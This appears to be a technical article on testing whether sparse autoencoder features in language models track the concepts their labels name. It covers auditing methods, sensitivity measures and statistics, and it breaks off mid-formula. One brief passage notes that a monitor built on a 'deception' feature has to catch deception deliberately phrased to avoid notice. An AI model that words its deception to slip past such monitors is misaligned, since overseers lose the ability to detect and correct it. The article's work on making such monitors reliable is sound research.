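# Testing whether a model feature tracks the concept in its label: counterfactual and adversarial methods

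## Features, labels and the inputs a label is meant to cover

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers search these activations for features, which are numbers computed inside the network that are high on some inputs and low or zero on others. They usually give each feature a label, a short description such as "Golden Gate Bridge", "errors in code" or "apology". A label applies to far more text than anyone has checked. For example, "apology" covers letters, court statements and text messages that nobody has written yet. Testing a label means finding out whether the feature also tracks the concept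 in unchecked text, or only tracks something that usually accompanies the concept.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

Neurons are hard to label, even though a single neuron, one entry in the list of activations, is the obvious candidate for a feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) inspected 50 random neurons in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they typically activated in several unrelated contexts. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than a layer has neurons. On this account, each feature corresponds to a direction, a particular mixture of many neurons, and the directions overlap slightly.

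A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns to pull such mixtures apart. Its encoder takes the activation vector *h* at one token and computes a much longer vector *z*. The entries of *z* are the features, which the literature also calls latents. Its decoder multiplies each entry of *z* by a fixed direction, adds the results together and so tries to rebuild *h*. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the usual training objective in this general form:

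$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - (b + Dz)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)\right]$$

The columns of *D* are the feature directions and *b* is a constant vector. The squared term is the reconstruction error. Ω(*z*) is a penalty that grows as more features are active or as their values rise, and λ sets how heavily training weights this penalty against reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues penalized the sum of the feature values and used an encoder that sets negative values to zero. Other designs build sparsity into the encoder. TopK keeps a fixed number of features for each input, BatchTopK keeps a fixed total across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU sets feature values below a learned threshold to zero.

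SAE dictionaries are large, but few of their features are active at once. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Google has since released GemmaScope 2, an open collection of SAEs and related tools. It covers every model in the Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lets users search 50 million of them.

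The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. It doesn't refer to human concepts, so a feature may match a whole concept, part of one, or a spelling pattern. Someone has to work out after training what each feature responds to.

### How features get their labels

The method now in general use goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), who studied neurons before SAEs were common. They showed GPT-4 text on which a neuron of the older model GPT-2 was active, along with the activation at each token, and asked it for a short explanation. GPT-4 then received only the explanation and predicted the neuron's activation at each token of other text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI's summary of the work, published under the same title, covers 307,200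 neurons. Just over 1,000 of them had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. OpenAI added that even a high-scoring explanation might do very badly on text unlike the sample, because it describes a correlation and not the mechanism behind it.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, turned this into a cheap procedure for SAE features. It has three steps:

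1. Run the model and the SAE over a large sample of text (10 million tokens in their case) and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a language model 40 short excerpts on which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a description.
3. Give the description to a language model as a scorer, mix excerpts that activate the feature with excerpts that do not, and ask which are which. In *detection* the scorer judges the excerpt as a whole. In *fuzzing* it judges whether the marked tokens are the right ones.

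A description gets a high score if it helps the scorer sort the excerpts, and guessing gets about 0.5. EleutherAI, which developed the procedure, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

Most work on SAE features in 2025 and 2026 has kept this outline and varied the choice of examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to write each label from the 40 excerpts that activated the feature most, then scored the label on 50 activating and 50 non-activating excerpts. This cost about $50 for 540 features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range, and adds a harder set of negatives, on which a similar feature is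 active. *np_max-act*, one of Neuronpedia's own labelling methods, shows the explainer the top activating tokens and the texts around them.

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the pipeline with different random draws of activating examples from the same body of text. They describe this pipeline as the basis of most evaluations of SAE interpretability. For three of the four scores they studied, including detection, the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores hardly changed between draws, so a high average for a whole SAE is poor evidence about any one of its labels.

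### What a label covers

A label's extension is the set of all inputs to which it applies, seen or unseen. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) uses a strict reading of a label, under which the neuron activates on "all and only" the texts that refer to the concept. This claim is false if the neuron activates on a text that doesn't refer to the concept or fails to activate on one that does.

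Suppose an SAE feature's strongest activations are all on sentences like "I'm so sorry I missed your call", and a language model has labelled the feature "apology". To test the label, a researcher first chooses a threshold above which the feature counts as firing. An SAE computes a value at every token, so for whole sentences the researcher also needs a rule, such as taking the highest value in the sentence. If the feature doesn't fire on "Please forgive me", that is a miss, because the label applies. If it fires on "the house was in a sorry state", that is a false alarm, because nobody has apologised.

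Together, the two errors suggest that the feature responds to the word "sorry", which is a cue, a surface property that usually accompanies a concept without being the concept. They also suggest a rival label, another description that fits the examples seen so far but covers a different set of inputs. Under the rival label "the word *sorry*", neither result is an error, because the feature fired where the word was present and did not fire where it was absent. Misses and false alarms exist only relative to a label, so a researcher who finds them can often revise the label instead of discarding the feature.

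| Input (invented) | Expected under "apology" | Expected under "the word *sorry*" |
|---|---|---|
| I'm sorry I broke the vase. | fires | fires |
| The train leaves at nine. | silent | silent |
| Please forgive me. | fires | silent |
| The house was in a sorry state. | silent | fires |

In everyday text, most apologies of this kind contain "sorry", and most uses of "sorry" occur in apologies or expressions of regret. The feature's top examples would therefore look like the sentence about the vase whichever label is right, and randomly drawn text would look like the sentence about the train. A scorer using either label would sort nearly all of this text correctly, so a good score on sampled text doesn't show which label is right. Human raters would have the same problem if they saw the same examples, and Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues report in *Beyond Top Activations* that existing crowdsourced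 evaluations typically cover only the inputs with the highest activations.

Real features show the same ambiguity. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that the explainer, shown only the top examples, labelled as being about buffers, things that separate or protect, in chemistry, computing and elsewhere. When the explainer saw examples from the whole range of activations, its label also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television heroine. The narrower label scored 0.74 on detection and the broader one 0.93. This suggests that the feature responds in good part to the letters "buff", which was not apparent from the strongest activations alone.

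Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that fired on a Python function in which the variable "right" was misspelled as "rihgt". The labels "Python bug", "typo" and "typo in code" all fitted this example, so they tested the feature on inputs that fitted some of these labels but not others. It fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on a division by zero, which involves no misspelling, but not on typos in English prose. They settled on the label "code error", but added that they had not shown the feature to cover every kind of error and suspected that many features together do so.

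Their caution reflects the fact that misses are harder to find than false alarms. A researcher can look for false alarms by reading texts on which the feature fired, and Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate about 1,000 activations for each of several features in this way. Misses don't appear in a record of activations, so a researcher has to obtain text that fits the label without using the feature to select it. Templeton and colleagues reported more trouble doing this at scale and without bias.

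### Why the difference matters, and how to test for it

People use labels so that they don't have to look at the examples. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* gives this as the purpose of automatic labelling, and says that the labels are often wrong. A rough label does little harm when someone is browsing, but it causes problems when someone reads it as a statement about what the model represents and acts on it.

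Suppose a company uses the invented feature to count how often its assistant apologises. On ordinary conversations the count would be about right, even if the feature only responds to the word "sorry". The company then tells the assistant to stop using that word. The assistant keeps asking for forgiveness, but the count drops to almost nothing and the company concludes that the apologies have ended. The label was adequate for the text researchers had checked it on, but it failed when the wording changed.

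The stakes are higher for other labels. Templeton and colleagues found features they connected with deception, sycophancy and security flaws in code, and they warned against reading too much into their mere existence. A monitor built on a "deception" feature has to detect deception that is phrased in unusual ways and lacks the usual cues, perhaps because someone chose the wording to avoid notice.

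If the invented feature does not activate on "Please forgive me", then "apology" is too broad a label for it. But the miss is little evidence about whether the model recognises apologies, because the model may still represent this one elsewhere. Large SAEs often split a concept among several features. For example, the single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest of the three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet corresponded to eleven finer ones in the largest.

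Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a description of a feature as a hypothesis and grade the evidence for it. They count selected activating examples as weak evidence, correct predictions on unseen positives and negatives as moderate, and passing tests with hard negatives and counterexamples as stronger. The tests below follow roughly that order, starting with those that take little effort and can rule out a bad label early.

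1. **New instances.** Collect or write fresh apologies in many forms and count how many make the feature fire.
2. **Minimal pairs and contrast sets.** Compare inputs that differ in one chosen respect, such as two apologies for the same broken vase, one with "sorry" and one without.
3. **Edits to one attribute.** Take many existing texts, change a single property in each, and measure how far the activation moves.
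4. **Search with a language model.** Ask a language model for inputs likely to break the label, run them, and let the results guide the next attempts.
5. **Search by optimisation.** Let an algorithm alter the input step by step, to raise the feature where nobody apologises or to suppress it where somebody does.
6. **Interventions inside the model.** Set the feature to a different value while the model runs, and check whether the output changes as the label would lead one to expect.

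## Turning a label into a claim that can fail

A one-word label can't fail a test, because it leaves open what would count as failure. "Apology" doesn't settle whether a feature ought to fire on "I'm sorry for your loss", or how strong an activation has to be before it counts. A researcher therefore has to fix five things before running any test:

- the inputs to which the label applies
- the activation above which the feature counts as firing
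- the token positions at which to read the activation
- the population of inputs over which the claim holds
- the direction of the claim: that the feature fires whenever the label applies, that it fires only when the label applies, or both.

A researcher who makes these choices after seeing the results can make almost any result fit the label.

### Which inputs fall under the label

Machine-written labels often don't make clear which inputs they cover. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues examined the labels that GPT-4 had written for GPT-2 neurons and found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of them. One label was "mentions of pizza and related food items". This could cover the ingredients of pizza, all Italian food, or both, so if the neuron doesn't activate on "lasagne", we can't tell whether that counts against the label.

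The word "specifically" causes a similar problem in another label from the set, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". Firing on a question mark is a false alarm if the label covers only periods, but if periods are just the main example, the feature should fire there and not firing is a miss. Even "years between 2000 and 2003" was ambiguous, and the researchers decided that it includes 2000 and 2003.

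The instructions to the judge can introduce the same looseness. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the prompt tells the judging model to count a feature as present if the text has the feature's property "or is related to the feature's concept". Under that rule, the judge could count a letter of condolence as an apology. The judge needs the same written definition as the researcher, including rulings on the borderline cases.

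Other labels are clear enough but cover far more than the feature responds to. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes an SAE feature with a Neuronpedia label about web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, but texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Another feature had a label about third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Treating such a label as a claim about every text it covers exposes the problem, which someone who treats it as a rough topic may never notice.

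Human annotators also leave conditions out. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 SAE features that experts had labelled by hand and found that 82.1% shared their exact label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. The experts distinguished some of these in their notes, for example as firing in "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts", but not in the labels. They wrote notes for 70 of the 722 features, and 39 of those notes contained hedges such as "mostly" or "except". The 82.1% is a poor guide to SAE features in general, since McCann observes that many of the features come from one conceptual region. The notes are more useful evidence because they record conditions that the experts noticed but left out of the labels. A testable claim should include those conditions.

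Huang and colleagues suggest replacing English with a formalism that has fixed rules of interpretation, such as a programming language. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) partly does this with a structured language for labels, which has separate elements for exact tokens, forms of a word, categories of meaning and the surrounding context. In such a language, "the token *sorry*" and "the category *apology*" are visibly different labels. Whatever the notation, though, someone still has to define each category of meaning, for example by deciding whether condolences belong to "apology".

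### The claim and its two directions

Write *a*(*q*) for the activation of a neuron on an input *q*, and *S* for the set of inputs that the label denotes. The claim that Huang and colleagues test is then:

$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in S, \quad \text{for every } q \in Q$$

*Q* is the set of inputs in the test. It has to be finite, but *S* is usually infinite, because people can refer to the year 2001 as "2001", as "the year before 2002" and in endless other ways. *Q* also has to include inputs outside *S*, such as "pizza" when the label is about years, because otherwise a neuron that fires on everything would pass.

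Either a miss or a false alarm refutes an "if and only if" claim, but some uses only need the claim to hold in one direction. A researcher who uses a feature to collect examples of apologies can tolerate misses, while someone who relies on a "deception" feature as an alarm may care most about misses.

Testing in only one direction is not enough to choose between rival labels. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with an imaginary neuron that fires on pets and a test set of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

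| Label | Share of the label's pictures on which the neuron fires | Share of firings that the label covers |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 100% | 67% |
| cat | 100% | 33% |
| pet | 100% | 100% |
| animal | 50% | 100% |

Only "pet" passes the tests for both misses and false alarms. A test for misses alone would also accept "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow, and a test for false alarms alone would also accept "animal", which is too broad.

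### Threshold, token position and population

The formal claim above uses the simplest threshold, zero, which counts every weak activation as firing, but labels often describe only the strong ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, a scorer that worked from the labels recognised on average only 64% of the examples that activated a feature, according to the paper because the labels reflect the top examples and miss weaker ones. Raising the threshold removes many weak firings that the label doesn't explain, but it can also turn correct firings into misses. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing a threshold by averaging one of their scores over all possible thresholds. That works for comparing labels, but anyone who will act on the feature's firing needs a particular threshold and has to test the label there.

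No threshold helps distinguish two labels that differ only in how strong a response they predict. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) demonstrates this with 80 artificial features, each with a correct description and a false one. Both descriptions agreed on which scenes activated the feature, but the false one reversed the order of the stronger and weaker activations. A yes-or-no test gives the same answer for both, so the claim has to include the order if it matters.

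The choice of which tokens to read can change a result just as much. Huang and colleagues took the highest activation over the tokens of the word or phrase being tested. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, read each feature only at the last token of the sentence. A feature that fires at "sorry" but not at the full stop would pass under the highest-value rule and fail under the last-token rule. But the highest-value rule makes false alarms more likely in long texts. If a feature fires by accident on one token in 1,000, independently each time, it will fire somewhere in about 2% of 20-token sentences and about 63% of 1,000-token documents. The texts inside and outside the label should therefore have similar lengths.

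Of these choices, labels most often leave out the population of inputs. Karne varied the population in a test on Gemma 3 27B, using Neuronpedia's labels and 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian speakers write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert between them without loss, so the two versions of a sentence differ only in script. Karne selected feature-sentence pairs in which the feature had a label about content and fired on both the English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. At layer 53, the features then failed to fire on 7.3% of English rewordings, 25.6% of the Serbian versions in Latin script and 34.6% of those in Cyrillic. One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on every version of a sentence about a Polish skier except the one in Serbian Cyrillic.

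Karne chose the sentences because the feature had already fired on them, not because the label applied, so these rates measure how consistently a feature fires under rewording and translation, not its sensitivity. They are still good evidence that a claim about "Olympic athletes" should specify the languages it covers.

The population also determines how much a false alarm rate matters. Suppose the invented "apology" feature fires on 90% of apologies and on 1% of other sentences. In a test set that is half apologies, about 99% of its firings are correct. In customer emails where one sentence in 100 is an apology, fewer than half of the same feature's firings are correct.

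### What audits of existing labels have found

Huang and colleagues ran the first detailed audit of this kind in 2023. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 in GPT-2 XL whose labels had scored at least 0.8 under OpenAI's original method. They looked for misses by asking GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases covered by each label and having it write a sentence around each one. They looked for false alarms by searching a large body of text for passages on which the neuron fired and asking GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. They checked the resulting sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

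The researchers treat a label as a prediction of when the neuron fires. Precision is therefore the share of inputs fitting the label on which the neuron fires, and recall is the share of the neuron's firings that the label covers. The labels had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 0.56. So the neurons did not fire on about a third of the inputs they should have fired on, and half of their firings in the test fell outside the label. If the neuron is instead treated as a detector of the concept, the researchers' precision is its sensitivity, their Type I errors are its misses, and their Type II errors are its false alarms.

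The labels carried some information, since labels paired with neurons at random scored an F1 of zero. But the correlation between F1 and the original score was −0.1, so within this top group a higher score didn't indicate a better label. Labels about form, such as spelling, had a sensitivity of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. Some errors suggested a better label. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the weekdays it missed had no "on" before them. The researchers also changed neurons' values while the model ran, to test whether the model uses what the neurons encode.

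GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and these labels were for single neurons, so the figures are not an estimate for current SAE labels. More recently, Puri and colleagues took 1,000 random features from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and had a language model write texts to fit each label. They then measured how well the feature's activations separated these texts from random ones, on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). Neuronpedia's labels averaged 0.43 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.29 for one with about 65,000. Labels made with the researchers' own revised procedure reached 0.57 and 0.46, so part of the shortfall came from how Neuronpedia had made its labels. One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt" but had the label "belt". The label fitted the feature's strong activations on natural text well, but texts written from the label did not activate it reliably.

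Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, had more success with some labels that they asked language models to convert into regular expressions, which are exact patterns that a program can match against text. About half of these labels matched the feature's firing almost perfectly, and the others were too broad to varying degrees. The check was informal, and it provides little evidence about labels such as "apology", because many of the features respond to a single word or punctuation mark, which suits regular expressions.

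Some labels have no evidence to audit. *Follow the Features* (2026) looked up its four most important features on Neuronpedia and found no activation records for three of them. The fourth activated most strongly on spaces before numbers and on the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's", which did not clearly fit its label.

### Why a sampled score can miss the error

Huang and colleagues show with a short calculation that a label can score well on sampled text and still be wrong about half of what it covers. Suppose a neuron has the label "year 2000 and 2001" but fires only on "2000". OpenAI's method scored each label on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five drawn at random. An excerpt that mentions only "2001" can't be among the strongest five because the neuron doesn't fire on it, so the error can show up only in the random five.

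Let *p* be the share of the corpus that contains the discriminating case, here "2001". One random excerpt lacks it with probability 1 − *p*, and five independent excerpts all lack it with probability (1 − *p*)⁵. The chance that at least one of them contains it is:

$$1-(1-p)^5$$

When *p* is 0.1%, this comes to about 0.5%. In 199 samples out of 200, the score would contain no evidence against the label. Larger samples help slowly:

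| Random excerpts | Chance of including the case if *p* = 0.1% | Chance if *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 3,000 | 95.0% | over 99.9% |

Recent evaluations are still near the top of this table. Van der Ben and colleagues used ten random non-activating sentences per feature, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used 50. Even finding the case once may not be enough, because one wrong prediction among 20 excerpts leaves accuracy at 95%, which most readers would consider strong.

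Oikarinen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by deliberately altering correct labels. In one check, they made a label too narrow by deleting half of its positive cases at random. In the other, they made it too broad. A useful score should fall in both checks. The common methods that failed included scoring on a mixture of top and random examples. F1 and the ordinary correlation coefficient passed when computed without this biased sampling.

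In some corpora *p* is zero. Dugan and colleagues imagine a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", in a corpus where "Tom" never appears anywhere else. The label "Tom" would get a perfect score however many excerpts the researcher drew from that corpus. To find the error, the researcher has to write a sentence with "Tom" but without "Hello". If half of a test set consists of such sentences, *p* is 50% and five inputs have about a 97% chance of including at least one. But a researcher can write these sentences only after thinking of the condition the label may have left out.

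### A specification for "apology"

Listing rival labels is a practical way to come up with such conditions. For the invented "apology" feature, at least three rivals fit the strongest activations: the word "sorry", any expression of regret or sympathy, and any polite set phrase. The researcher writes down what to expect under each label before running the model.

| Input (invented) | Apology | The word "sorry" | Regret or sympathy | Polite set phrase |
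|---|---|---|---|---|
| I'm so sorry I missed your call. | fires | fires | fires | fires |
| I apologise for shouting. | fires | silent | fires | fires |
| I'm sorry for your loss. | silent | fires | fires | fires |
| He cut a sorry figure at the party. | silent | fires | silent | silent |
| I regret never learning to swim. | silent | silent | fires | silent |
| Thank you for your patience. | silent | silent | silent | fires |

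The sentence about the missed call can't distinguish between the four labels. The condolence is more informative, because if the feature didn't activate on it, that would count against all three rival labels. Each sentence is only one example of its kind, so the full test needs many of each.

A complete specification for this invented case could read as follows:

- **Extension.** The label applies if the writer, or a speaker quoted directly, takes responsibility for something and expresses regret or asks for pardon. Requests for forgiveness and company apologies count. Condolences and reports that somebody apologised do not. Sentences on which annotators disagree stay out of the score.
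- **Firing.** The activation exceeds 10% of the feature's highest value in a fixed sample of ten million tokens.
- **Position.** The highest value at any token of the sentence decides, and all sentences have between 10 and 25 tokens.
- **Population.** English sentences of the kind found in emails, letters and text messages, none of them from the texts used to write the label.
- **Direction.** Both: the feature fires whenever the label applies and only when it applies.
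- **Test set.** 200 apologies, half of them without "sorry", and 200 other sentences, half of them with "sorry".
- **Pass mark.** The feature fires on at least 90 of the 100 apologies with "sorry" and at least 80 of the 100 without it. It fires on no more than 10 of the 100 other sentences in each group.

Each group needs its own mark. If the researcher had collected naturally occurring apologies and 95% of them contained "sorry", a feature that responded only to that word would have a sensitivity of 95%. In the test set above, it would fire on all 100 apologies with the word and none of those without it, so it would clearly fail.

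The pass mark depends on what the label is for. It could allow more errors for a rough count of apologies and might allow far fewer for an alarm. If the feature fires on 70 of the apologies without "sorry", the label "apology" has failed this test, even if none of the listed rivals fits better. The researcher can revise the label or look for another rival, but can't lower the mark to 70 and report a pass.

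## Testing whether the feature fires on new instances of the concept

The simplest way to look for misses is to produce new instances of the concept, run the model on them and count how often the feature fires. If a feature labelled "apology" fires on 14 of 20 new apologies, its measured sensitivity is 70%. The main difficulty is obtaining the apologies. A researcher can write or collect texts that fit the label, or produce more texts like the feature's activating examples. These two methods can give opposite results for the same feature.

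### Starting from the label or from the examples

Suppose a feature labeled "apology" fires only on the word "sorry". A language model given only the label would probably write some apologies with "sorry" and some without, and the feature would miss the ones without it. If the model is instead given fifteen activating examples and writes ten more texts like them, the new texts will probably all contain "sorry", because the examples do. The feature would then fire on all ten, even though it responds to the word "sorry" and not to apologies in general.

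A label-based test therefore examines the label and the feature together, and a miss may be the fault of either. An example-based test needs no label, so its misses count against the feature alone, but a perfect score doesn't support any particular label. Running both tests helps to locate the problem:

| Texts written from the label | Texts modelled on the examples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
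| feature fires on most | feature fires on most | label and feature agree on ordinary instances |
| feature misses many | feature fires on most | the label is wrong or too broad |
| feature misses many | feature misses many | the feature is unreliable, or responds to something narrower that nobody has noticed |
| feature fires on most | feature misses many | the new texts may not really resemble the examples |

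Published label-based scores differ in strictness. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), a language model writes one set of texts that should activate the feature and one set of neutral texts. The label passes if the feature's mean activation is higher on the first set. A feature labeled "apologies" could pass this test while firing on only one apology in ten, provided it doesn't fire on the neutral texts.

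Puri and colleagues scored Neuronpedia's labels from 0 to 1 with a method that *Semantic Regexes* also uses. This score is stricter because it depends on how often a text written from the label activates the feature more than a random text does. The random texts come from a natural corpus, because a language model that has to avoid a concept may write unnaturally. But neither score measures the share of instances that the feature misses.

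### Finding instances in natural text

A language model may also keep writing the same few kinds of apology. In *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, an Anthropic update from July 2024, Turner, Jermyn and Batson avoided this by having Claude recognise instances in existing text. They tested the labels of four features that Templeton and colleagues had presented as clear examples: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated from 0 to 10 how relevant each concept was to 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens. The researchers then checked whether each feature was active anywhere in the snippets rated highly for its concept.

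The bridge came up too rarely to yield enough snippets. The other three features did not activate on most of the snippets that contained their concept, including snippets that Claude and human checkers rated as highly relevant. One passage about proteins that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue received a 10 for brain sciences, but the brain sciences feature did not activate on any of its tokens. Any activation above zero counted, so a strict threshold can't explain the misses.

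Some of the other misses are more debatable. A forum exchange about ring roads and tunnel-boring machines received a relevance rating of 9 for transit infrastructure, but a text can be relevant to a label without being an example of it. Even so, the misses contrast with Templeton and colleagues' earlier finding that when these same features activated strongly, the text fitted their labels very well.

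Other features fired on some of the instances that these features missed. A feature that responds to descriptions of tourist attractions' history fired on every snippet rated 9 or 10, but not on all those rated lower. Another feature tended to fire near the word "brain" where the brain sciences feature often did not. Turner and colleagues suggest that several features may together represent a broad topic, but they could not explain all clear instances this way.

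### Measuring sensitivity without a label

The features in that test might have been reliable detectors of something narrower than their labels. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, removed this ambiguity as far as they could by leaving the label out. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on 2 million tokens of text and collect 15 activating examples for each feature, each cut to the activating token and the ten tokens on either side. Ten are the strongest examples, and five come from a random draw that favours stronger activations.
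2. Show these to GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and have it write new texts that share their common traits.
3. Run the model on ten of the new texts.
4. Take the share on which the feature fires as its sensitivity.

In early trials, the new texts activated the features less often when the researchers added an automatic label to the instructions. They attribute this to labels that were too general or imprecise.

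The main experiment used an SAE with about 1 million features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well. But among 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretability, the usual measure, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (about 2%) had 0.2 or less. The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24.

Poor imitations by GPT-4.1-mini could also have caused the low scores, so the researchers had human annotators, one of whom was an author, check the texts. Each annotator compared one text with several activating examples, without knowing where that text came from. Of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, the annotators judged 79% indistinguishable from the examples. They said the same of 83% of 24 texts that did activate it. They rated all 16 texts written for a different feature as weakly related or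 unrelated. The samples are small, but poor imitation is unlikely to explain most of the misses.

The check can't rule out a narrower trigger that the annotators also overlooked. If the invented feature fired on "sorry" only after "so", it wouldn't fire on a text with "I'm very sorry", even though that text would look just like the examples. The misses would then be evidence that a label such as "apology" leaves out a condition, and the feature might still be consistent. The position of the key word can also matter. Eight interpretable features had a sensitivity of zero, and three of them may have scored zero because the generated texts began with the words that should have activated the feature.

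The results also apply only to a minority of features. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 and kept 2,061. They excluded features with fewer than 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens, and features that stopped firing on more than a tenth of their own examples when those examples were shortened. The remaining features therefore tend to be common and need little context. In a separate collection of smaller SAEs, the second rule removed about 36% of the features and raised average sensitivity from 0.830 to 0.983.

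Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about 1 million. The filter removed 51% of features from the first group and 79% from the second, which could bias the comparison, but the trend held under other cutoffs and after an adjustment for how often features fire. Tian and colleagues report the same trend in smaller SAEs of seven designs, though the differences there must be slight because the average sensitivities after filtering are all between about 0.98 and 0.99.

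### What ten hits out of ten can show

Each feature's score rests on ten texts, which is enough for an average over thousands of features but says much less about any one of them. If a feature's true sensitivity is *s* and the texts are independent, it fires on all ten with probability *s*¹⁰. The lowest sensitivity that is still compatible with ten hits at the 95% confidence level is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

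$$s^{10}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s=0.05^{1/10}\approx 0.74$$

A perfect score thus supports only the claim that the feature fires on at least about 74% of such texts. A claim of 90% would require 29 hits without a miss.

Chance also affects the low scores. If all 1,347 interpretable features had a true sensitivity of 80%, we would expect about 44 to score 0.5 or less, but almost none to score 0.2 or less. The 23 features that did score 0.2 or less are therefore stronger evidence of low sensitivity.

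Assuming that a feature's ten texts are independent also overstates how much information they provide, because GPT-4.1-mini wrote them in a single response and they tend to be similar. Among these texts, 28% of pairs shared a run of at least two tokens, compared with 18% of pairs of natural examples.

### Why a feature drops out when the wording changes

One known cause of misses is feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "mathematics" does not fire on an input because a more specific one such as "algebra" fires instead. Another possible cause is how the SAE selects active features. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* highest-scoring features for each input. A feature can drop out of the top *k* even if its own score hardly changes, because other features now score higher.

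They took texts on which a feature was active, had GPT-4o paraphrase them, reviewed the paraphrases by hand and measured how often the feature stayed active. As in Karne's translation test, this measures consistency under rewording, although the researchers call it sensitivity. The researchers trained SAEs of three widths on GPT-2, each with three values of *k*, and report the average for "rare" features, which they define as active on 0.5% to 5% of a sample of activations:

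| Factor varied | Values | Average sensitivity of rare features |
|---|---|---|
| *k*, the number of features kept | 32 / 64 / 128 | 0.645 / 0.591 / 0.497 |
| Width of the dictionary | 3,072 / 6,144 / 12,288 | 0.575 / 0.589 / 0.570 |

Raising *k* improved the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activations but made rare features less stable. The proposed explanation is that a larger *k* admits more features that only just qualify. Let *m* be the distance between a feature's score and the cutoff on the original text, and let *η* be the change in that distance after paraphrasing. Then

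$$\Pr(\text{feature drops out})=\Pr(\eta<-m)$$

so features with a small *m* should drop out most often if paraphrasing shifts scores by similar amounts. They did. In the eighth of cases closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% in the eighth farthest from it. A JumpReLU SAE, which uses thresholds instead of ranks, showed the same pattern, with 61.8% dropping out in the group nearest the threshold and 1.5% in the farthest. Many misses of this kind therefore involve features that were barely active to begin with. Someone who counts only strong activations as firing would exclude those cases from the start.

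The proposed repair, pairwise rank stabilization, adds a penalty to the SAE's training. For a text *x* and its paraphrase *x*′, the penalty for each feature *i* that is active on *x* is

$$\lambda\,\max\left(0,\ \gamma-\left[a_i(x')-B(x')\right]\right)$$

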